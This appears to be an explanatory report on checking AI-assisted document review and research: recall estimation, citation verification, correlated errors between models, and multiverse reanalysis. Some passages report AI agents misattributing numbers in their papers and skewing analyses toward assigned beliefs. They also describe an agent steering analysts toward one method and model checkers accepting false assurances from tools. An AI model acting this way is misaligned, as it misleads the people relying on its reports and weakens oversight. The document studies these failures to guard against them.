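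A reviewer who knows that a sampled document came from the discarded pile may expect it to be irrelevant and read it less carefully. Grossman and Cormack compare such reviewers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from whoever asked the question. The remedy is to mix the sampled documents with others and hide where each came from, as Blair and Maron did with their lawyers. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) describes the use of such blind judgements in a large review for a lawsuit over an insurer's collapse.

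Finally, recall gives every relevant document equal weight. In the worked example, the 900 missed documents might all be copies of one newsletter, or they might include the only memo showing that the company knew about a danger. If exactly one discarded document would overturn the assessment, a sample of 1,500 from 90,000 has a one in 60 chance of containing it. The judge can at least grade the importance of the 15 missed documents found in the sample. If one is crucial, the best estimate is that the discarded pile holds about 60 like it, although the true number could be anything from two to more than 300. An elusion test is therefore a good way to find out whether a tool regularly misses a common kind of document, but it is unlikely to find a single decisive one.

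### A control set judged in advance

A control set is a random sample of the whole collection that someone judges before the tool runs. Afterwards, the team checks which of the relevant documents in the set the tool kept:

recall = relevant control documents kept / all relevant control documents

The tool's decisions can't influence whoever judges the control set, because the tool hasn't made any yet. The team can also use one control set to compare several tools. But it must keep the set out of the training material, or the tool will do better on the control documents than on the rest. Early judgements can go out of date, because lawyers often learn what matters in a case by reading the documents, and might judge the control set differently a month later.

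The main drawback is the time it takes to judge the documents, because only the relevant ones in the set help to measure recall. The table shows how many documents someone must judge to find 100 relevant ones, and how long this takes at one minute per document. Even with 100 relevant documents, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way if the true recall were 80%.

| Share of the collection that is relevant | Documents to judge | Time |
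|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 17 hours |
| 1% | 10,000 | 167 hours |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 1,667 hours |

Sellers and consultants often obscure this by describing a sample of 385 documents as having a "margin of error of ±5%" and one of 2,400 as having a margin of ±2%. Grossman and Cormack correctly object that these margins don't apply to recall. For example, if 1% of a collection is relevant, a sample of 2,400 will contain about 24 relevant documents. If the tool kept 18 of those, estimated recall is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 90%.

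Because of this cost, elusion tests are joining or replacing control sets as the preferred check in legal work, according to ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*. An elusion rate is easier to estimate, but a team that wants recall still needs to find enough rare documents. The software company Relativity offers one test that gives only the elusion rate and another that samples every kind of document and also estimates recall. Its *Project Validation and Elusion Testing* recommends the second to users who are unsure which to choose, partly because regulators often ask for recall.

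A team can judge fewer documents by dividing the discarded ones into groups and sampling some groups more heavily than others. Relevant documents are usually more common just below the cut-off than at the bottom of the ranking, so a team might judge one in 20 of the first group and one in 200 of the second. It then estimates the number of relevant documents in each group and adds the results. Webber notes that this gives a more accurate estimate when the groups contain different shares of relevant documents. Sampling this way helps less if the software has put an unusual kind of relevant document at the bottom, where the team samples least.

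### When to stop reading a ranked list

A team that reads down a ranked list uses a stopping rule to decide when to stop. The simplest rules are rough. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes teams that stop after a fixed number of rounds, which makes the cost predictable but ignores how many relevant documents there are. Another rule is to read 2,399 documents plus 1.2 more for each relevant one found, so a team that had found 1,000 would stop after 3,599. The figure of 2,399 is the sample size for an elusion test with a nominal 2% margin of error, and people in the field became attached to it.

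Other teams stop reading when relevant documents become scarce. This is sensible if the ranking is good, since each further hour of reading turns up less. But a run of irrelevant documents may only mean that the team has exhausted the kind of document the software has learned to recognise. If the relevant emails all rank near the top and the relevant spreadsheets start 5,000 places further down, the team will stop before reaching the spreadsheets.

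Control sets allow stricter rules. A team that wants 80% recall might judge a control set containing 30 relevant documents, read down the list, and stop after finding 24 of the 30. Many teams do something like this, but Lewis, Yang and Frieder show in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) that it falls short of the target on average. This is because the team checks its estimate repeatedly and stops the first time it is high enough, which may be when the estimate is too high by chance.

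Lewis and colleagues show this with a collection in which every document is relevant and the target is 50% recall. With ten control documents, the team would stop at the fifth. Ten random documents divide the list into 11 gaps of equal average length, so the fifth comes on average 5/11 of the way down, where recall is about 45%. With 1,000 control documents, the shortfall would be tiny.

A stopping rule that reaches its target on average also has a large chance of falling short in any particular case. One rule proposed by Lewis and colleagues therefore makes the team wait until it can be confident of reaching the target. To be 95% confident of 80% recall, the team must find 28 of the 30 relevant control documents instead of 24, based on the binomial distribution. With 300 relevant control documents, it could stop after finding about 252, or 84% of them rather than 93%, so a larger control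 set reduces how far the team reads past its target. Lewis and colleagues found that this reduction usually outweighs the extra work of judging more control documents.

### Known and planted documents

A test that takes less work is to check whether the search finds documents the team already knows to be relevant. *Existing evidence on the impact of changes in marine ecosystem structure*, a survey of environmental research, tested its search against 30 articles that the reviewers had listed as important. A search of one database, Web of Science, found 25. Three of the others were not in that database, and the search terms missed the other two. Adding Scopus and Google Scholar raised the total to 29, which the reviewers described as 96.7% comprehensiveness.

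That figure probably overestimates recall. The reviewers had adjusted their search terms to find as many of the listed articles as possible, then tested the search on those same articles. Articles that specialists can name from memory also tend to be well known and well indexed. The test is more useful for diagnosis, because the team can look for the cause of each failure, such as a database that doesn't hold the article.

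Planting documents solves part of this problem. Someone outside the team writes or selects documents that would be relevant, adds them to the collection before the search, and keeps a list. The estimate is simple:

recall = planted documents found / documents planted

This method assumes that planted documents are as hard to find as real ones, which is difficult to arrange. Someone who writes them knowing the search question will tend to use its words, whereas real documents often use words that nobody predicted, as Blair and Maron found. The number of planted documents is also usually small, which makes the estimate of recall imprecise. If the tool finds 18 of 20, the 95% interval for recall is about 68% to 99%. The organisation must also remove every planted document afterwards, which matters greatly in an archive of evidence or intelligence, and make sure that the ranking software hasn't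 learned from them in the meantime.

An analyst can plant documents to test for a specific failure that random sampling would almost never detect. If she worries that the tool ignores scanned pages or reports in Somali, she can plant ten of each and find out in an afternoon.

### Comparing two searches

Two searches can reveal something about what both have missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Epidemiologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many cases a disease register has missed, as *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* explains. For documents, the formula is:

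estimated total = (relevant found by A × relevant found by B) / relevant found by both

Suppose search A finds 300 relevant documents, search B finds 200, and 150 documents appear in both. A found 75% of B's documents. If B's documents are typical of all the relevant documents, A also found 75% of the total, so the total is 400. The two searches found 350 different documents between them, which leaves about 50 that neither found.

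The formula assumes that both searches cover the same fixed collection, that the same standard of relevance applies to both, and that duplicates have been matched correctly. Most importantly, it assumes that B is equally likely to find a document whether or not A found it. This is rarely true, because some documents are easier than others for every search to find.

The resulting error can be large. In a set of 1,000 relevant documents, 500 might be easy to find and 500 hard. If each search finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, each finds 500 documents, and about 410 of these appear in both searches. The formula then estimates a total of 610. Together the searches have found 590 different documents, so the team would conclude that it was missing about 20 when it was missing 410. Two AI assistants that use the same search engine would probably cause this kind of error. If the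 two searches tend to find different things, as when one is in English and the other in French, the formula overestimates what is missing.

A second search is still worth doing when the formula can't be trusted, because it shows what kinds of document the first search missed. In *Modular literature review*, 29 extra searches produced 25 records, four of which the main review had probably missed. A screener had wrongly rejected one of the four, and another had an abstract that didn't mention the outcomes reported in the full article. The team could do something about screening errors, but not much about incomplete abstracts.

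Researchers have also adapted capture-recapture for deciding when to stop reading. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates how many documents are still missing by squaring the number that exactly one method found and dividing by twice the number that exactly two found. For example, 60 documents found once and 90 found twice would suggest about 20 still missing (3,600/180). *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) tested this in simulated reviews, with one rule based on the best estimate and a more cautious one based on a 95% interval. The cautious rule achieved recall similar to earlier methods with less reading. But the approach needs its own way of choosing which documents people read next, and Lewis and colleagues note that users of commercial software usually can't change how it chooses them.

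### Results from lawsuits

Most of these methods developed in technology-assisted review, because each side in a lawsuit wants proof that the other has searched properly. Much of the evidence comes from Maura Grossman, a lawyer and psychologist, and Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo in Canada. Grossman and Cormack say that courts in the United States, Ireland, the United Kingdom and Australia have approved technology-assisted review, citing their own work directly or indirectly.

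The best-known study is Grossman and Cormack's *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (2011). They used a public competition in which teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the bankrupt energy company Enron for documents on set topics, such as the shredding of files. They compared five searches by two teams that combined software with human judgement against an estimate of how well law students and professional reviewers would have done by reading the whole collection. They based the estimate on those students' and reviewers' judgements of a sample.

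The technology-assisted searches had an average recall of 76.7%, compared with 59.3% for people reading everything, though this difference was not statistically significant. The difference in precision was much clearer, with 84.7% for the technology-assisted searches and 31.7% for people reading everything. On average, people on the technology-assisted teams read 1.9% of the collection for each topic.

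Many of the human reviewers' mistakes were oversights. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that reviewers had missed on two topics and judged that only 4% were debatable. In one of the missed documents, an employee wrote that he would be shredding until 11 a.m. The reviewer had marked it as irrelevant to the destruction of documents.

However, Cormack's own team ran four of the five searches, and he and Grossman classified the human errors themselves. The competing teams could also influence the standard of relevance by appealing against the reviewers' judgements to a senior lawyer. This may have favoured the teams, although Grossman and Cormack argue that the errors nobody appealed made the human reviewers look better than they were. The study is good evidence that skilled teams with software can match people who read everything, but weaker evidence that an ordinary law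 firm with an ordinary product can.

### Why 88% against 64% was not a fair comparison

In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of generative AI with an established ranking tool, both sold by Relativity. The two reviews covered the same 45,004 documents from an archive of opioid litigation. The AI found 88% of the relevant documents, while the ranking tool and a team of 24 reviewers found 64%. Cameron predicted in *Gen AI TAR* that every seller would soon have these numbers on its slides.

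Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and argued that the two figures measure different tasks. The AI's result included every document it selected, while the ranking tool's included only those that the reviewers then also marked as relevant. Both were measured against the judgments of a specialist who reviewed 1,000 random documents and found 73 relevant. The reviewers had rejected 34% of the documents that this specialist accepted, so no tool could score above 66% if its selections also needed the reviewers' approval.

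| Tool | Recall when the reviewers decide | Recall when the tool decides |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | 59.5% | 88% |
| Ranking tool | 64% | 97.2% |

The headlines compared the top right of this table with the bottom left. In either column, the ranking tool has the higher recall. But its 97.2% recall requires accepting all 34,409 documents it put forward, which is 76% of the collection. Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that using the tool this way would probably cost too much. The AI found most of the relevant documents with a far smaller selection, about 22% of the collection judging by its precision of 28.6%.

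They also report that their own method, trained on the reviewers' decisions about 2,000 documents, roughly matched the AI. The sample contained only 73 relevant documents, so small differences between methods mean little (the 95% interval for the AI's 88% is 78% to 94%), and all the results come from one lawsuit.

The case also shows how much recall depends on who judges the documents. The specialist rejected 61% of the documents that the reviewers had accepted. Such disagreement is common. Grossman and Cormack's 2021 article estimates that a specialist who read an entire collection would score only about 65% recall and 65% precision if a second specialist judged the work. Experience does not guarantee consistency either. In *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, Harbison, Grossman and colleagues observed several anomalous patterns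 in how trained barristers reviewed documents for an Irish lawsuit. An organisation that reports 90% recall should therefore say who judged the sample, and ideally have a second person judge part of it.

### AI screening in systematic reviews

Systematic reviewers have more reason than lawyers to want perfect recall. *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy* points out that missing a single study could change a review's conclusions. It also suggests that a review estimating how well a test or treatment works may need a large, unbiased set of studies more than a complete one. Losing 10% of the studies at random may barely change the result, but losing 5% could make it badly wrong if those are the trials in which the drug failed.

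An average can also hide poor results in individual reviews. *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews* found that searching Embase, MEDLINE and Google Scholar together gave an overall recall of 96% across many reviews, but any one review had a 33% chance of missing more than 5% of its studies.

Tests of language models as screeners have given inconsistent results:

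- *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* puts the models' recall at 86.6%, about the same as human screeners', but reports that humans were better at rejecting irrelevant papers.
- *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* measured a recall of 67.5% for LLaMA 3.3 and 80% for LLaMA 4 Scout, two models that the researchers ran on their own computers. They concluded that neither should exclude studies without a human check.
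- *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) had a second model criticise the first one's decisions. The models' confidence scores became much better guides to whether they were right, but recall improved only modestly.
- Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, trained a small model on one review in which people had rated more than 8,500 titles and abstracts. Its weighted F1 score rose by 81% over the untrained version.

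The last result gives little information about missed studies. A weighted F1 score weights each category by its size, and most abstracts in a review are irrelevant, so a model could raise its score a great deal by getting better at rejecting irrelevant ones.

A recall of 80% would be poor for a tool that works alone, but it could be useful in a second screener. If a person finds 87% of the eligible studies and a model finds 80%, together they find about 97%, provided their misses are independent. They would find fewer if both tend to miss the same studies.

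The reference standard is a problem here too. *Efficacy of Large Language Models for Screening of Systematic Reviews* (Shin, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro by having them repeat the screening for a published review of antibiotics in joint replacement, starting with 165 articles. In a test of this kind, a model appears to make a mistake when it includes a study that the original reviewers wrongly excluded. A set of 165 articles will also usually contain too few eligible ones to distinguish a recall of 85% from one of 95%.

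### The guidance for reviewers

In November 2025, four organisations that set standards for systematic reviews published a joint *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*. They were Cochrane (medicine), the Campbell Collaboration (social policy), JBI (healthcare) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. The statement makes reviewers ultimately responsible for their work, including the decision to use AI. Reviewers must report their use of AI openly and, according to NYMC's *AI Use in Evidence Synthesis*, be able to show that it has not compromised the rigour of the review.

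The statement (Flemyng et al., 2025) warns that commercial interests often drive the development of AI tools, and that the tools are often opaque about their limits and lack proper validation. Reviewers have to show that a tool is good enough, but its maker may not have published the evidence they need. A team can produce its own evidence with a control set, a random sample of the abstracts that two people screen without seeing the tool's decisions.

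The four organisations also support RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis), a set of recommendations by more than 30 authors. According to slides from Cochrane, its three papers cover recommendations for practice, building and evaluating tools, and selecting and using them. What counts as acceptable validation is still being discussed, and it was a listed topic when project members spoke at the US National Academies. A universal minimum for recall would be hard to justify, since missing studies matters less in a quick overview than in a review used to decide whether patients get a drug.

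### When nobody can sample the discarded documents

An analyst who uses a web search engine or a closed commercial assistant can't draw a random sample of what the tool left out, because nobody outside the company has a list of the pages the tool searched. The results may also change from week to week. She can still detect some failures.

The easiest test is to check whether the filter finds documents one already knows. The plan for a review of greenhouse gases from farmland, *Are greenhouse gas fluxes lower from ley or perennial fallow*, describes how the team tested a Google Scholar search this way with reports and theses. The search found all but one. When the team looked for the missing thesis by its title, they found a web page that contained every word of the original search, so the search should have returned the thesis, but it was not in the top 300 results. The team could not have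 discovered this by reading the results more carefully.

The analyst can also change the query and check which documents drop out of the results. EDRM's *Validation of Results*, a guide for legal teams, recommends sampling the documents that an earlier search found and a revised one does not. If several of them are relevant, the revision has harmed the search. This method does not require access to the discarded documents, but it can only reveal those that at least one version of the search has found.

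A second search helps most when it differs from the first. An analyst might use another search engine, ask a colleague to write the queries, search in the local language, or follow the references in documents she has already found. None of these is likely to be enough alone. *Automated citation searching in systematic review production* tested citation-following software on 27 reviews and found that its recall exceeded 80% in only three.

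An analyst can sometimes estimate how much an AI assistant misses by building a small control set without it. Suppose she wants to know how well the assistant covers a ministry's announcements on fuel imports. She picks ten dates at random, reads everything the ministry published on those days, and finds 20 relevant announcements. She then asks the assistant about fuel imports in several ways and counts how many of the 20 it retrieves. If it retrieves 17, she can report an estimated recall of 85% for that ministry's website, with a 95% interval of roughly 62% to 97%. This estimate would not cover leaked documents, local newspapers or pages the ministry had deleted, and she would have to repeat the test after the company updated the assistant.

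## How can a summary, its citations and its conclusions be checked?

The most dependable way to check a summary is to split it into separate claims, read the source behind each one, and then look for evidence that the summary's conclusion is wrong. Software can do part of this work, but it still approves some unsupported claims and rejects many sound ones. Asking a second AI model helps less than people might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. A data analysis also needs to be rerun with other reasonable analytical choices.

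### Checking one short answer

Suppose an analyst asks an assistant whether a shipyard can still build large ships, and receives this invented answer:

> The yard can no longer build large ships. It lost 40% of its welders in 2025 (union newsletter), and its only heavy crane is out of service (safety inspection).

She splits the answer into three claims and opens the cited passages.

| Claim | Cited passage | Verdict |
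|---|---|---|
| The yard lost 40% of its welders in 2025 | Numbers fell from 500 to 300, but 150 welders moved to the company's new site across the river | Right number, misleading meaning |
| Its only heavy crane is out of service | Inspectors closed the crane on 9 March | Supported for March, but not for today |
| The yard can no longer build large ships | None | An inference from the other two claims |

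A source on the right subject can still contradict the claim it is cited for. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* gives the example of a report that described a Taylor series, a tool in calculus, as a finite sum of terms. The report cited a textbook page that covers Taylor series but defines them as infinite sums. Someone who only glanced at the page would probably have accepted the citation.

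The analyst then looks for evidence against the conclusion. If the yard were still building large ships, she would expect to find steel deliveries, a replacement crane or a launch date, so she searches for each. She finds a local newspaper report that the yard hired a floating crane in May. The conclusion is now doubtful, which she could not have discovered from the cited sources because neither mentions the hired crane.

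### When there are too many claims

A long report may contain hundreds of claims. The analyst should check every claim that the conclusion depends on, then a random sample of the others. She shouldn't choose the sample herself, because she might pick claims that are easy to check or already look suspicious.

Finding no errors in a sample of claims only puts an upper limit on the error rate, as with a sample of discarded documents. The table shows the highest error rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence when the sample has no errors, and the time needed to check the sample at five minutes per claim.

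| Claims checked, all sound | Highest plausible error rate | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 50 minutes |
| 30 | 9.5% | 2.5 hours |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5 hours |
| 100 | 3.0% | 8.3 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 25 hours |

If a sample of n claims contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the report's error rate is the value of p that satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. This limit is slightly too high when the sample covers much of the report. For a report with 120 claims, finding no errors in a sample of 30 rules out 10 or more errors (about 8% of the claims) with 95% confidence.

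Small samples are much better at exposing a bad report than at proving a good one. If a quarter of the claims are unsupported, which would not be unusual for the agents in *Cited but Not Verified*, ten random checks will find at least one of them 94% of the time. Checking claims cannot show what the report left out, however many are checked.

### Automated support checks

An automated support check fetches the page cited for each claim and uses a language model to judge whether the page supports the claim. The highest-scoring model in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* had an F1 score of 0.75. If its precision and recall were equal, a quarter of the citations it approved would not support their claims, and it would reject a quarter of the citations that did. However, only 18% of the citations in the test supported their claims, which made those citations hard to pick out.

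A citation checker may do much worse on unfamiliar material than on its developers' own test. *AtomCite* (2026) describes a checker that breaks each claim into its smallest parts and approves a citation only if the source supports all of them. With most of the models tested, it was about 92% accurate on examples the developers had generated, but only 70% accurate on an outside benchmark. There, 83% of the citations it approved were good, but it approved only half of the good ones. The developers attribute this to the benchmark's looser definition of support, and accuracy rose to 77% when they also accepted partly supported claims.

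Paying for a larger model may not improve citation checking. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) compared checkers on 208 human-labelled claim-passage pairs. When the checkers were set to catch the same share of unsupported citations, a small model that runs on a local computer did about as well as a strict, leading commercial one.

Numbers need a different check, because a number can be genuine but measure something other than what the text claims. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 numerical claims in papers written by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's own files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. A simple search for the number would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed figures.

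Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a program that also tests whether the words around a number match the right result. People judged that 78 of the 85 numbers it approved (92%) could be traced to the right source. But it approved only 23% of all the numbers, and most of the numbers it rejected were traceable too. A pass is therefore good evidence that a number is traceable, but a failure only means that a person should check it. A language model given the same files confirmed more of the correctly attributed numbers, but it also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

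### Does a second AI model make a good checker?

A second model can catch a mistake only if it doesn't make the same one. Suppose two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and let r be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both models get exactly the same questions wrong.

both right = 0.64 + 0.16r

both wrong = 0.04 + 0.16r

| Correlation (r) | Both right | Both wrong | Chance they are right when they agree | Share of one model's errors that the other gets right |
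|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 4% | 94% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 67% | 7% | 90% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 12% | 86% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 77% | 17% | 82% | 16% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 80% | 0% |

When two models' errors are independent, their agreement raises the chance that an answer is right from 80% to 94%, but when the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the chance rises only to 82%. Disagreement is still useful at any correlation below 1, because it shows that at least one model is wrong.

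In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If an organisation pairs the two best models, their errors may therefore be less independent than it expects.

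*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. It gave 568 questions to GPT-4o and to models from the Claude and Gemini families, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.77. Earlier research it cites puts the figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. The 0.77 can't be compared directly with the figures in the table above, because it is based on how far each forecast was from the outcome rather than on whether an answer was right. Surprising events may also explain some of the correlation, because they push every reasonable forecast off in the same direction.

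Taking a majority vote among several models does not necessarily improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote because the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The comparison is slightly unfair to voting, since the weaker models also had a vote and nobody knows in advance which model will be best.

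These tests mostly measured what models answer from memory. A checker that reads the cited page has an easier task, and its errors may overlap less with those of the model that wrote the summary. Its verdict still depends on which model does the checking and how. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave a second AI judge the same instructions and marking scheme as the original judge, and it passed twice as many of the 30 agent-written papers.

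### Checkers that trust other tools

An AI checker can also accept a reassuring statement without looking at the evidence it was given. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to find security flaws in short pieces of code. The models also received notes in the style of a code-analysis tool. Some notes gave false reassurance that a missing safety check was present, and others gave false warnings that an existing check was missing. The models could have disproved either kind of note by reading the code.

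When given false assurances, DeepSeek's deepseek-chat found 64% of the flaws, compared with 75% when given true notes about the same parts of the code. The models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 each lost 19 percentage points. False warnings did not significantly reduce accuracy for any of the 11 model configurations tested. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on sound code from 67% to 79%, apparently because the warning made it look for the safety check and find it.

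Deepseek-chat disputed the false warnings in 80% of its answers but the false assurances in only 28%. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate request to verify each note, it refuted 79% of the false warnings and 76% of the false assurances. It could usually detect a false assurance when asked to verify it, but often didn't check without being asked.

Telling the models to treat assurances as unverified claims seemed to work at first, but on new code the improvement was much smaller and no longer statistically significant. Checking each note against the code in a separate step, then showing the model which notes the code contradicted, worked better. This raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66% on new examples. Qwen-plus's rate rose from 78% to 84%, which could be due to chance.

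Liu and Gao wrote the false notes themselves, and some of the models were not misled, so the experiment does not show how often such notes mislead models in practice. It also tested code rather than summaries, but summaries contain assurances too, such as "no later ruling contradicts this". It would be sensible for a checker to verify these assurances separately, without seeing any note that an earlier tool has already confirmed them.

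### Rerunning an analysis under different choices

In the farm trial, the AI agent persuaded analysts to adopt one of two defensible methods, a problem that checking citations would not have revealed. An analyst can test whether a conclusion depends on such a choice by repeating the analysis with every reasonable combination of choices, called a multiverse analysis.

Suppose an analysis of the farm programme involves three decisions with two options each, which makes eight possible analyses. If the programme looks worthwhile in all four analyses that count farms equally and in none of the four that weight them by production, the conclusion depends on the weighting. The analyst should report both results and explain which weighting suits the cooperative's purpose. If the programme looks worthwhile in seven of the eight, the conclusion is fairly robust, but this doesn't mean it has a 7/8 chance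 of being true, because some analyses may be better than others.

Human experts can also reach different conclusions from the same data. In a 2018 study, 29 teams used one dataset to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

AI agents can now repeat such an exercise cheaply. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 AI analyses of three datasets, including the one on referees. Analyses of the same data often reached opposite conclusions. The share that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between agents told that it was implausible and agents strongly encouraged to find support for it. Excluding the third of analyses that an AI auditor rejected narrowed this gap but did not close it.

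Reviewers may find no major error in analyses that reach opposing conclusions. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents opposing beliefs on four questions, such as whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state. The agents' results tended to match their assigned beliefs. An AI reviewer still found no major error in 86% of the 160 analyses. Panels of three human experts reviewed a sample of 40, and in 31 of these most of the panel found no major error. The reviewers saw summaries of the methods, so they could not have caught mistakes in the code.

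In the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, describing a hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. The agents in the experiment by Miao and colleagues may have diverged further because each tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds before choosing one to report. Agents with opposing beliefs had almost the same results in the first round and diverged later. An analyst who checks an agent's work should therefore ask how many models it tried as well as whether the reported one is sound.

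Miao and colleagues propose a measure for this, the m-value, which is the probability that a plausible analysis would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. They calculated it for an earlier study in which human teams analysed the immigration data, and 13.5% of the teams' analyses fell in the most extreme 5% of plausible analyses.

AI review did not make AI agents converge on a better method in *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026). Gao and Xiao had 150 agents test six hypotheses about ten years of trading in a US investment fund. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. Written reviews by other AI agents left the spread of results almost unchanged. When the agents saw the five top-rated reports, many copied a different method: 87% of those that had used dollars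 switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

Gao and Xiao then had AI agents list the choices behind ten published papers, reject the unreasonable options and rerun the analyses. The share of reruns that kept both the direction and the statistical significance of the published result ranged from 0% to 78%, depending on the paper and the outcome. The share that kept the direction, significant or not, was usually much higher. In one paper, 58% of the reruns that used the published definition of the outcome kept the result, compared with 2% of those that used an alternative definition.

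These figures don't show that the papers are wrong, because the AI agents decided which alternatives were reasonable and sometimes required a stricter statistical test than the original papers used. A similar project, *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), analyzed each paper once and had a single AI auditor rate the options. Its authors say they do not know how much the results would change if other agents repeated the work.

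Expert review can rule out many apparent problems. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, had AI agents reproduce 20 published cancer papers and test alternatives to the authors' choices. The agents flagged 55 of 579 reproduced findings because they might depend on one of those choices. A medical expert on the team examined ten of these in depth and concluded that nine did not overturn the finding and one needed further review. In one of the nine, the agent had used a broader definition of bone cancer that added 3,974 records and changed which disease the analysis covered.

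A rerun can also miss choices that nobody lists. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents fitted a trend to the data, although 58% of human teams in a similar study had used an approach based on relative changes instead. Other choices appear in an agent's code but not in its written report. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, call these "silent decisions" and describe a tool that finds them by comparing the code with the report. An analyst who receives only the report can't make this comparison, so she should ask for the code too.

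### What checking costs and what to check first

Checking everything can take longer than doing the work unaided. Suppose an assistant's answer contains 30 claims and each takes an analyst five minutes to check, or two and a half hours in total. If she could have written the answer herself in two hours, she has lost time even before correcting any errors. If finding the sources herself would have taken two days, she still saves a lot of time. She could also check only the eight most important claims and a random ten of the rest, which would take an hour and a half but leave a higher risk of error.

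Rerunning an analysis now costs little in computing. Each analysis by Miao and colleagues took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, and Gao and Xiao's reruns cost a median of $56 per paper. Paying the experts who must decide which alternatives are reasonable is likely to cost more. If an expert spent two hours on each of the 55 findings flagged in the cancer papers, the review would take 110 hours, and most of the flags might not matter.

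The analyst should therefore begin by checking whatever would change the conclusion if it were wrong. In the shipyard example, she should find out whether the yard has a working crane before she checks the number of welders. Software can test for dead links with almost no effort, so she can run it before she reads anything. In a data analysis, she can first vary the one or two choices that specialists disagree about most and rerun the analysis, then try every combination of choices only if the decision is important enough.

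## Which changes in tools and working practice reduce over-reliance?

People rely less on wrong AI advice when a tool makes them think about the problem before they accept its answer. This doesn't eliminate over-reliance, and people tend to find such tools more complicated to use. Explanations and confidence scores seem to help little on their own, and training helps with some errors but not others. Most of the experiments used members of the public and tested advice that people could see, so they provide little evidence about documents that a filter has hidden.

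### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "cognitive forcing functions", a term from medicine for anything that interrupts a quick judgement and makes a person reason about it, such as a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis. The results cover 199 crowd workers recruited through Amazon, who looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and replaced it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions, but on a quarter of the meals it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

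The ordinary designs immediately showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation. The three forcing designs gave the same information, but one made people answer first, another made them wait 30 seconds, and the third showed the suggestion only if they clicked a button. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to replace. Its third row is calculated from the other figures and the AI's 25% error rate.

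| Result | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: person followed it | 64% | 48% | Not applicable |
| AI wrong: person was right | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| AI right: person was wrong | 28% | 33% | 60% |
| All meals: person was right | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing people to think recovered less than half of the accuracy they had lost to wrong suggestions. The effects of the three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering before seeing the suggestion works better than a 30-second wait.

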